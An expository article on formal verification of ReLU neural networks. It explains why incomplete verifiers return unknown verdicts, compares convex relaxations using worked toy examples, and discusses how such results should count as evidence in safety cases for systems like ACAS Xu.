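# What an unknown verdict from an incomplete neural network verifier should mean in a safety case

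## What a verifier answers and what a safety case asks

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. Many verifiers analyse a simpler mathematical approximation that includes everything the network can do and some things it can't. This makes them fast, but a run can end with neither a proof that the limits hold nor an input that breaks them, a result called an unknown verdict. Engineers who want to put a network into an aircraft or a medical device often also have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Verification results can be part of that evidence, and some of them will often be unknown verdicts.

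### The verifier's question

A neural network is a function built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) identifies the most common activation function as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive otherwise. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches between these states, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

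*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two small example networks, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. One computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The other has the same layout, but its weights are messier and it is hard to tell from them what it does. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it looks like it also computes the larger input, but slightly inaccurately.

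Someone who wants to rely on that guess needs more than three data points. They could state it as a property, a claim that every input in a given set produces an output in a given safe set. For example, the property could be that for every pair of numbers between 0 and 100, the output lies within 1 of the larger number. The margin at an input is then 1 minus the error, which is positive when the network is inside the limit and negative when it is outside. At Bollig's three inputs the margins are 0.95, 0.97 and 0.79. But calculating the output for (100, 0) by hand with the same weights gives 107.9, so the margin there is −6.9 and the property is false. The property is true if the inputs are limited to pairs between 0 and 10. The worst case is then (10, 0), where the network returns 10.85 and the margin is about 0.15.

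Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the verification problem in this form. Write $C$ for the input set and $f(x)$ for the margin at input $x$. The task is to find

$$f^* = \min_{x \in C} f(x)$$

and the property holds if $f^*$ is above zero. The calculation of the margin can usually go into the network as an extra layer, so the verifier only ever has to deal with one number. For image classifiers and the like, a common choice is the one that Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, use: the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and $C$ is a small box around a single example.

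### Three ways a run can end

A verifier rarely needs to compute $f^*$ exactly. A lower bound above zero proves that the true minimum is above zero too. An input whose margin is zero or less is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If the verifier finds neither, the verdict is unknown. A negative lower bound alone is inconclusive, because $f^*$ could still be on either side of zero.

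Bollig's second network shows that a lower bound on the margin can be negative whether the property is true or false. A crude upper bound on the network's output adds up the largest value each of its three ReLUs can take on its own, as though all three could reach those values at once. For pairs of inputs between 0 and 10, this gives an upper bound of 20.8, while the larger input can be as small as 0, so the margin is at least −19.8. For pairs between 0 and 100, the same method gives a lower bound of −206.6 on the margin. Both bounds are correct and both verdicts are unknown, but the property is true on the smaller set and false on the larger one.

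A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier can fail to prove a true property however long it runs, as the crude sum would. (Soundness on paper doesn't guarantee a sound program. Zhou and colleagues caught three well-known verifiers reporting proofs of properties with known counterexamples.)

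Complete verifiers also return unknown verdicts, because they run under time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of the field's annual contest, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an unknown result scores zero. Treating those last three alike is fine for ranking tools, but a safety case should name the cause, because a crashed program and a loose bound need different repairs.

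### Why exact answers are expensive

With three ReLUs, the exact minimum is easy to find. Over pairs between 0 and 10, one of the neurons in Bollig's second network never switches off and the other two can switch, which leaves three regions. The network is linear in each region, so the worst margin is at a corner of one of them. But $n$ neurons that can switch allow up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and a network of practical size may have hundreds or thousands of such neurons.

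Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the trouble goes deeper than the choice of method. They took 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, and rewrote it as a question about networks. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three given literals (a variable or its negation) to be true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU is enough to compute

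$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),$$

which equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Add up these values over $n$ clauses, and the network can output $n$ only if some assignment satisfies them all. (Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast general method for deciding which outputs a network can reach would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. No known method is fast in general, but a short hint makes a "yes" easy to confirm. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs a gap in the original argument by using a list of which ReLUs are active as the hint, so that linear programming can confirm the counterexample exists. Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists. That problem is in coNP, the class where a short hint makes a "no" easy to confirm. Unless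 P = NP, no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time for every ReLU network.

Verification can be hard even for simple networks. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is coNP-hard even with two layers and one output, for every input set that contains an open set, so the difficulty does not come from an unusually shaped input set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a hardness result for networks only four neurons wide. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks on networks with 300 ReLUs each, and only five timed out.

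### What a failed attack leaves open

When no proof is available, the natural next step is to search directly for a counterexample, which is called an attack. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the input set and repeatedly takes small steps in a direction that lowers the margin. If a step leaves the set, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it. After a fixed number of steps, it restarts from another point. Finding a counterexample settles the question. Finding none shows for certain only that the points PGD visited were not counterexamples, which was also true of Bollig's three points.

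Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at 260 chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. They then searched for these planted counterexamples using PGD, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several attack strategies. The attacks missed 206 of them. On the two networks where the team measured the distance, the planted counterexamples lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network gets right, inside boxes that extend 0.2 or 0.5 units in each direction. Because these networks were designed to hide counterexamples, the count doesn't indicate how often attacks miss them in ordinary networks. It does show that an attack can be very thorough and still fail to find a counterexample that exists.

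### What goes into a safety case

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety case as a justification of a system's safety "for a given application in a defined operating environment". The case starts from a top claim, which the writer breaks down into narrower claims until evidence, such as a test report or a verifier's log, can support each one directly. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence and the narrower claims to the broader one.

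A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument for it. The writer must either answer the defeater or openly accept it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic, documented search for defeaters, modelled on the hazard logs that safety engineers already keep, partly because people building a case want it to succeed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that each defeater needs a written rationale, especially when someone dismisses it. One of its example defeaters is a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim.

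One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid an intruder. An early version kept its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory of current avionics hardware at hundreds of megabytes, so memory is still an obstacle. The top claim of a safety case for the replacement might be that the networks give acceptably safe turn advice to this aircraft in this airspace. A narrower claim might be that they never advise "clear of conflict", meaning no turn, when another aircraft is approaching head-on.

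Katz and colleagues expressed the head-on situation as a property. It covers every input in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, while the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not receive the best score. Their verifier proved this for all 42 networks they tested, which is good evidence for the narrower claim.

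Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. If the safety case claims that this property holds for the whole system, those four unknown verdicts are a defeater.

### The gap between the two

Even if the four runs had finished with proofs, the top claim would not follow. Properties of a single network output leave out the motion of the two aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the ACAS Xu networks together with that motion. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that only flies straight. Even under these generous assumptions, their method usually took less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision. In one case, the aircraft was already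 moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. These results do not contradict the head-on proofs, because those proofs cover one advisory at one moment and a collision depends on a sequence of advisories.

A network can also violate a property without making the system less safe in that respect. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 networks to the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option when the intruder is distant and slow. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

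A verifier looks for a minimum. One bad input in $C$ makes the property false, however rarely that input occurs in service, and inputs outside $C$ have no effect on the result, however common they are. Judging safety usually requires something closer to a frequency. Zhao and colleagues use the probability that the system fails on a random demand,

$$\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{\text{output at } x \text{ is wrong}\} \cdot p(x),$$

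where $p$ is the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs that the system will meet in use. In their view verification can support low-level claims, such as robustness around one input, but cannot by itself justify a claim about the safety of the whole system.

The network in the proof also differs from the one in the aircraft. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed one rounds at every step. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to demonstrate that the formal model is valid and to report verification evidence in terms meaningful to a safety engineer.

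A proof or a counterexample answers the verifier's mathematical query, and the person judging the safety case can reason from that answer about the system's behaviour in the world. An unknown verdict leaves the query open, but that person still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use.

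## Why a relaxation can leave a true property unproved

Minimising the margin over the network itself is hard, so an incomplete verifier minimises it over a convex relaxation, a convex set containing every behaviour of the network and usually some that the network cannot produce. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Minimising a linear function over such a set is easy because a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck at a point that isn't the minimum.) The lowest margin in the relaxation is a lower bound on the true minimum $f^*$, and the difference between them is the relaxation gap. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) notes that this gap can leave a query inconclusive even when the network satisfies the property.

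### A toy network

The following network is a toy, invented so that anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. It has one input, three ReLUs and one output:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

For inputs between −2 and 2, $h$ is zero up to $x = -1$, rises linearly to 1 at $x = 0$, falls linearly back to zero at $x = 1$ and stays there. Its true range is therefore 0 to 1, so the property "$h$ is at least −0.5" holds by a margin of 0.5.

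A neuron is unstable if it is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. All three neurons here are unstable, because $x+1$ runs from −1 to 3, $x$ from −2 to 2, and $x-1$ from −3 to 1. A stable neuron is linear over the whole set, so it needs no approximation. Relaxations of ReLU networks differ mainly in how they treat the unstable neurons.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. To bound a weighted sum, it multiplies each input's range by its weight (swapping the ends if the weight is negative) and adds up the results. To pass a range through a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both ends.

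In the toy network, the three ReLUs get the ranges 0 to 3, 0 to 2 and 0 to 1. The middle one has weight −2, so it contributes between −4 and 0. The sum is between −4 and 4. A lower bound of −4 doesn't prove that $h$ is at least −0.5, so the verdict is unknown.

For $h$ to reach −4, the middle ReLU would have to return 2, which requires $x = 2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ would have to return 0, which requires $x \le -1$. Interval bounds allow this combination because they don't account for the neurons sharing an input. The crude sum over the ReLUs of Bollig's second network was loose for the same reason. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) notes that most studies that encode networks as mixed-integer programs still use interval bounds because they are simple.

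### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation expresses its bounds as linear functions of the network's input. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepPoly, another well-known method, as mathematically identical to CROWN.

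Suppose an unstable neuron has an input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, and an output $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. CROWN puts the output between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid. CROWN uses slope 1 if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise.

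To find a lower bound on $h$, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. The lower line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is $x+1$, because 3 is larger than 1. The lower line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is 0, because 1 is smaller than 3. The upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $\tfrac12(x+2)$. Together these give

$$h(x) \;\ge\; (x+1) - 2\cdot\tfrac12(x+2) + 0 \;=\; -1.$$

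The terms in $x$ cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. The new bound is much better than −4, but it is still below −0.5, so the verdict remains unknown.

A deeper network needs the same substitution several times. CROWN writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs and replaces each ReLU with lines, which gives a linear function of the layer before. It repeats this until it reaches the network's inputs, where the linear function's minimum over a box is at one of the corners. To choose the lines, it first needs the range $l$ to $u$ for every earlier neuron, which it finds by running the same procedure on each one. In 2018, CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

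CROWN sets the slope to minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) reports that most methods choose their lines by area. But a small area at each neuron doesn't guarantee a tight bound at the output. An upper bound on $h$ needs a lower line for the middle neuron. That neuron's input runs from −2 to 2, so every slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area. But slopes of 0 and 1 both give an upper bound of 4, while a slope of ½ gives 2. Newer tools therefore adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. They can stop at any point because every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound.

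### The triangle relaxation

CROWN has to choose one lower line for each neuron. The triangle relaxation keeps both of the extreme ones:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three inequalities enclose a triangle, and it is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. All of them are linear, so finding the lowest output is a linear program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. For the toy network, the lowest output that the triangles allow at a given $x$ is

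$$\max(0,\,x+1) - (x+2) + \max(0,\,x-1).$$

This equals −1 for every $x$ from −1 to 1 and is higher elsewhere, so the triangle bound is −1 as well. At $x = 0$, for example, the middle ReLU returns 0, but its triangle allows anything up to 1. The weight of −2 turns that error of 1 into an error of 2, so the relaxation allows an output of −1 where the true value is 1. In general, a triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where its height is $u|l|/(u+|l|)$.

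The triangles do no better than CROWN here because CROWN's slopes happen to be the best possible ones for the lower bound on $h$. Wang and colleagues proved that, once the ranges of the neurons are fixed, linear bound propagation with the best possible slopes gives exactly the same bound as the triangle linear program. CROWN's slopes are not the best for the upper bound, where CROWN gives 4 and the triangles give 2.

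### Splitting the input

The property becomes easy to prove if the verifier splits the inputs at $x = 0$ and bounds each half separately. For $x$ from −2 to 0, the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ are always inactive. Only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is left, and its triangle gives a lower bound of 0. For $x$ from 0 to 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ are always active, so

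$$h(x) = 1 - x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \;\ge\; 1 - x + (x - 1) = 0.$$

Both halves have a lower bound of 0, which proves that $h$ is at least −0.5. In branch and bound, the verifier does this systematically by continuing to split the pieces where it can't yet prove the property.

| Method | Range of $h$ on −2 to 2 | Lower bound on −2 to 0 | Lower bound on 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −4 to 4 | 0 | −3 |
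| CROWN with its usual slopes | −1 to 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Triangles | −1 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| True values | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

CROWN fails on the left half because the input of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ now runs from −1 to 1, which makes slopes 0 and 1 tie. CROWN's rule sets the slope to 1, but 0 would have worked. Breaking ties the other way moves the failure to the right half. Optimising the slopes fixes the problem, and so does taking the better of the interval and CROWN bounds on each half.

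Interval bounds alone need at least seven pieces. They stay loose between 1 and 2 because $x$ still appears in three places, even though all three neurons are active there and none needs relaxing. An unknown verdict from interval bounds can therefore reflect a weak method more than a difficult property.

### A false property with the same bound

The property "$h$ is at least 0.1" is false, since $h(2) = 0$. The relaxation hasn't changed, so the triangle bound is still −1 and the verdict is still unknown.

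The same thing happens for any threshold between −1 and 1. The property is true for thresholds up to 0 and false above 0, but the triangle bound is always −1. That bound is 0.99 below the threshold for the true property "$h$ is at least −0.01" and 1.01 below it for the false property "$h$ is at least 0.01". Nobody could tell from these two gaps which property is true.

Splitting at zero proves the property with the threshold of −0.5. For the property with the threshold of 0.1, it raises the lower bound only to 0, and no further splitting can raise the bound above the true minimum. Running the network once at $x = 2$ gives a counterexample to that property.

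### The same function with different weights

The bound also depends on how the network happens to compute the function. The tent can be written with two layers of ReLUs:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big).$$

For inputs between −2 and 2, each inner ReLU has a range of 0 to 2, so the input of the outer ReLU lies between −3 and 1. The outer ReLU narrows this to 0 to 1, which is the exact range of $h$. Even interval bounds, the weakest method, therefore prove the original property for this network. The other network gets an unknown verdict, although it gives the same output for every input.

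Rewriting the network doesn't always help. Baader and colleagues proved that for any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds on some box of inputs. The function is simple, and a person can easily bound it by hand.

### How looseness accumulates

In a larger network, the errors from individual neurons add up. Suppose a network sums ten copies of $h$, each with its own input between −2 and 2. The true minimum is still 0, but each copy contributes −1 to the triangle bound, which is now −10. The sum is therefore always at least −0.5, but the bound falls 9.5 short of proving it. For the false property "$h$ is at least 0.1", the shortfall was only 1.1, so a larger shortfall isn't evidence that a property is false.

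Splitting also takes much more computation with ten inputs. If a piece leaves even one input unsplit, its bound is −1 or lower, so a verifier that splits inputs at zero has to split all ten. This produces 1,024 pieces, compared with two for a single copy of $h$.

Depth adds another source of error, because the range calculated for one layer determines the triangles in the next. Suppose the output of $h$ feeds into another ReLU. Since $h$ is never negative, this neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. But the triangles give its input a range of −1 to 2, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. When $h$ is 0, the new triangle allows an output of up to ⅔, where the true output is 0. Any later layers start from this wider range and widen it further.

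Interval bounds lose accuracy even in layers without ReLUs. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) examine this problem, known as the wrapping effect, in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*. For example, one layer might rotate a square by 45 degrees and the next rotate it back. If the square extends 1 unit from its centre in each direction, the smallest upright box around the rotated square extends about 1.41 units. The second layer restores the original square, but the interval calculation rotates the larger box and ends with one that extends 2 units, twice as far as the square itself.

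Krukowski and colleagues showed that a random rotation of $n$ neurons typically widens the interval box by a factor of about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, and that these factors multiply across layers. With 100 neurons per layer, the factor is about 8, so after five layers the interval box is about 32,000 times as wide as the original. The smallest box around the true set is only about 8 times as wide as the original.

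This happens because interval bounds don't let positive and negative effects cancel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) shows this for two linear layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. If each input can vary by $\epsilon$, the outputs can vary by $|W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon$, but the interval calculation gives $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$ because it removes the minus signs before multiplying. In the toy network, when $x$ is between 1 and 2, the three paths have slopes of 1, −2 and 1. These add up to zero, so $h$ is flat, but without the minus signs they add up to 4. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) derives the same kind of ratio between the two ranges for small input boxes in networks that process long sequences.

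How much this matters depends heavily on training. For very small input boxes on a four-layer image classifier, Mao and colleagues measured the true width of the output box as a fraction of the interval width. When they trained the classifier to resist PGD attacks with pixel changes of up to 2/255, its accuracy was 81.2%, but the fraction was 0.001, which can make interval bounds almost useless. Training the same architecture to have small interval bounds raised the fraction to 0.803 but lowered the accuracy to 63.0%.

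Linear bounds and triangles handle the linear layers exactly, so they avoid the wrapping effect. They lose accuracy only at unstable ReLUs.

### The single-neuron barrier

CROWN can be improved with better slopes and tighter ranges for the earlier neurons, but only up to a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) established this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They considered every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. For a ReLU whose input has a known range, the tightest such bounds form a triangle, so no method of this kind can give tighter bounds than the triangle linear program.

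Their less obvious result concerns dual methods. In the toy network, a dual method gives each ReLU its own separate input, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. It then multiplies the difference between each input and its correct value, $x+1$, $x$ or $x-1$, by a chosen multiplier and adds the results to $h$. In a real run of the network the differences are zero, so the total equals $h$. The lowest total is therefore a valid lower bound on $h$ for any choice of multipliers, and the method searches for the multipliers that make this bound highest.

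This looks promising because the calculation uses the real ReLU and no triangles. With prices of −1, 1 and 0, the total is

$$\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - z_1 + 1\big] + \big[z_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big] + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_3).$$

The terms in $x$ cancel. The lowest values of the three parts are 1, −2 and 0, so the bound is −1, the same as before. No other choice of multipliers gives a higher bound.

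The reason is that, once the prices are fixed, the total is a linear function of each neuron's input and output. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the smallest convex set that contains the curve, and for a ReLU that set is the triangle. The triangle comes back even though nobody put it in. Salman and colleagues proved the general version, which says that for given ranges of the neurons' inputs

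$$\text{any bound in the family} \;\le\; \text{triangle bound} \;=\; \text{best dual bound} \;\le\; f^*.$$

The theorem also covers activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, with the tightest convex set around each function's graph in place of the triangle. The family includes interval bounds, CROWN, DeepPoly and several separately developed dual methods. If the triangle bound is below zero when every neuron's range is as tight as the family can make it, all of these methods will return unknown, and extra running time won't change that. Unknown verdicts from several tools in the family may therefore all result from the same limitation. The theorem doesn't cover branch and bound, semidefinite relaxations or relaxations of several neurons at once.

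### Using a neuron's inputs together

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) overcame the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle describes a neuron only by its weighted sum $z$ and its output, so it allows the same range of outputs for every combination of inputs that gives the same $z$. The new relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains all possible combinations of the neuron's separate inputs and its output.

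A network can compute the larger of two inputs as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If both inputs are between 0 and 10, $x_1 - x_2$ is between −10 and 10, and the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU's output $r$ to be as large as $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 10)$. When both inputs are 10, this bound is 5, so the relaxation allows a total of 15, although the larger input is never more than 10.

The triangle allows 5 at that point because a weighted sum of 0 is halfway between −10 and 10, where the ReLU returns 0 and 10. But (10, 10) is a corner of the input box, so it isn't halfway between any two other points in the box. A convex set built from the separate inputs has to give the exact output there. For this neuron, the general formula of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduces to two upper bounds:

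$$r \le x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r \le 10 - x_2.$$

Adding $x_2$ to the second one gives an exact upper bound of 10 on the total. A verifier using the triangle relaxation returns "unknown" for the true property that the output never exceeds 12, while one using the joint relaxation proves it.

A neuron with many inputs can need exponentially many of these inequalities, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues add them selectively. Their algorithm first solves the triangle problem, then finds the inequality that the solution violates most at each neuron, which takes time proportional to the number of inputs. It adds those inequalities and solves the problem again. A faster version uses a single new inequality for each neuron in a CROWN-style calculation. The improvement at one neuron can be large, because in the worst case the triangle's extra error grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

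Each neuron in the toy network $h$ has only one input, so the joint relaxation is the same as the triangle relaxation and the bound stays at −1. The bound is loose because the three neurons share an input but are relaxed separately. Tightening it requires splitting or a multi-neuron relaxation.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the triangle linear program and two versions of a tighter relaxation on the first 1,000 test images of a handwritten-digit dataset, leaving out any that the network misclassified. On one small network, the triangle linear program proved robustness for 201 images, taking 50.5 seconds per image on average. The faster version of the tighter relaxation proved 279 in 8.7 seconds each, and the full version proved 429 in 136.7 seconds each. A gradient attack failed to find a counterexample for 842 images, so even the full version left 413 images with neither a proof nor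 a counterexample.

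## What a stronger relaxation can and cannot settle

### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several neurons at once, so it can improve on the triangle bound of −1 for the toy network $h$. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the outputs of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, then every input satisfies

$$r_1 - 2r_2 + r_3 \ge 0.$$

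The left side is $h$ itself, so this inequality proves that $h$ is at least −0.5.

Anyone who already knows the minimum of $h$ can write that inequality down, but a verifier has to derive it from the convex hull of the neurons' joint behaviour, the smallest convex set that contains it. Because $h$ is linear in its three ReLU outputs, minimizing it over the hull gives its exact minimum of 0. Baader and colleagues showed that this method gives the exact minimum for every ReLU network with one hidden layer, given enough computation.

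The computation grows quickly with the number of neurons relaxed together, so practical methods relax only small groups. k-ReLU, the first such method, jointly relaxes at most $k$ unstable neurons at a time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes keeping a single-neuron relaxation for most of the network and generating multi-neuron bounds for only a few selected neurons.

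### A network that no layerwise relaxation bounds exactly

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked what these methods could achieve if computation were free. They considered the best possible layerwise relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer's joint behaviour and passes the result on to the next layer. Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

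$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|.$$

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so this is an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers.

The true minimum of $f$ is 1. If both first-layer neurons are active, $u_1 + u_2$ equals $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1, so $f = 2 - (u_1 + u_2)$ is at least 1. If either neuron is inactive, its absolute-value term alone contributes 1 to $f$. The minimum is reached at the input (−1, 0), where $u_1 = u_2 = 0.5$.

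The corner (−1, −1) gives $(u_1, u_2) = (2, 0)$ and the corner (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). No input produces their midpoint, (1, 1), but it lies in the convex hull, and $f$ is 0 there. Constraints on the later layers can't remove this point, because in a layerwise relaxation they must be valid for every point that the relaxed earlier layers allow. The lower bound is therefore no higher than 0. The property "$f$ is at least 0.5" holds by a margin of 0.5, yet every layerwise relaxation returns unknown.

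The triangle relaxation also gives a bound of exactly 0 on this network. At (−1, 0) both first-layer sums are 0.5, and their triangles allow outputs of up to 1.4, so they also allow (1, 1). Moving from triangles to the full hull of each layer takes far more computation and doesn't improve the bound.

### How large the error can get

Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 and leaves the bound at 0. Mao, Zhang and Vechev used this kind of scaling to prove that for any input polytope and any number $T$, some network has a true minimum at least $T$ above the best layerwise bound. This result alone isn't very alarming, since the scaling would also multiply any threshold a user cares about.

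But the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the network's true output range. Suppose one input $x$ between −1 and 1 produces $u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The reachable points form two line segments that meet at (0, 1), and their convex hull is a triangle. The function $u_1(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$ is zero on both segments but 0.25 at the point (0.5, 1), which is in the triangle. Later layers can approximate a very large multiple of this function, so the true output stays close to zero while the relaxed output range becomes as wide as one likes. (The paper's appendix has $u_2$ as the first factor. That version isn't zero on both segments, but the argument works with $u_1$.)

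Some relaxations span several layers at once. One that spans the whole network can be exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev therefore considered relaxations that span any fixed share of the layers short of 100%. They inserted idle layers, which pass $u_1$ and $u_2$ on unchanged. If each linear map and each ReLU step counts as a layer, the example above has five. Adding 55 idle layers makes 60, and a relaxation that handles any 54 consecutive layers (90%) jointly still can't link what comes before the idle layers to what comes after them, so its bound is still no higher than 0. They use the same construction for any fixed number of layers and extend the result to activation functions such as tanh.

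Nobody would deploy a network with 55 idle layers. The theorem proves that each of these relaxations fails on some network, but not how often they fail on trained networks.

### Rewriting the network

Mao, Zhang and Vechev also give two ways to recover exact bounds. One is to rewrite the network. They state that for every network and input polytope, there is an equivalent network for which the best layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. To prove this, they add neurons to each hidden layer to copy the inputs forward.

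As described, this construction fails on the paper's own example. With copies of $x_1$ and $x_2$ alongside $u_1$ and $u_2$, the two corners give (−1, −1, 2, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 2). Their midpoint, (−1, 0, 1, 1), is in the hull and still gives an output of 0. The theorem is true for a simpler reason. The network $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 1)$ equals $f$ everywhere on the box, and since a ReLU is never negative, even interval bounds give the exact minimum of 1. A similar step handles the maximum. But whoever adds that ReLU must already know the minimum, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to verify anything.

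Joint relaxations have an advantage on some networks. For example, a network can compute the largest of ten inputs by repeatedly taking the larger of two. Mao, Zhang and Vechev calculate that, for inputs between 0 and 1, branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation must split the problem into 512 pieces to bound this network exactly. A joint relaxation bounds it exactly without splitting, because the reachable set stays convex at every layer.

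### Splitting as a route to an exact answer

The other way is to split the input set into pieces whose images remain convex at every layer. In the two-input example, it's enough to split into four pieces, according to which of the two first-layer neurons are active. Where both are active, $f$ is linear with a minimum of 1. Where only one is active, the other contributes exactly 1, and the remaining absolute value stays nonnegative under the relaxation. Where neither is active, $f$ is 2. With this split, even the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum.

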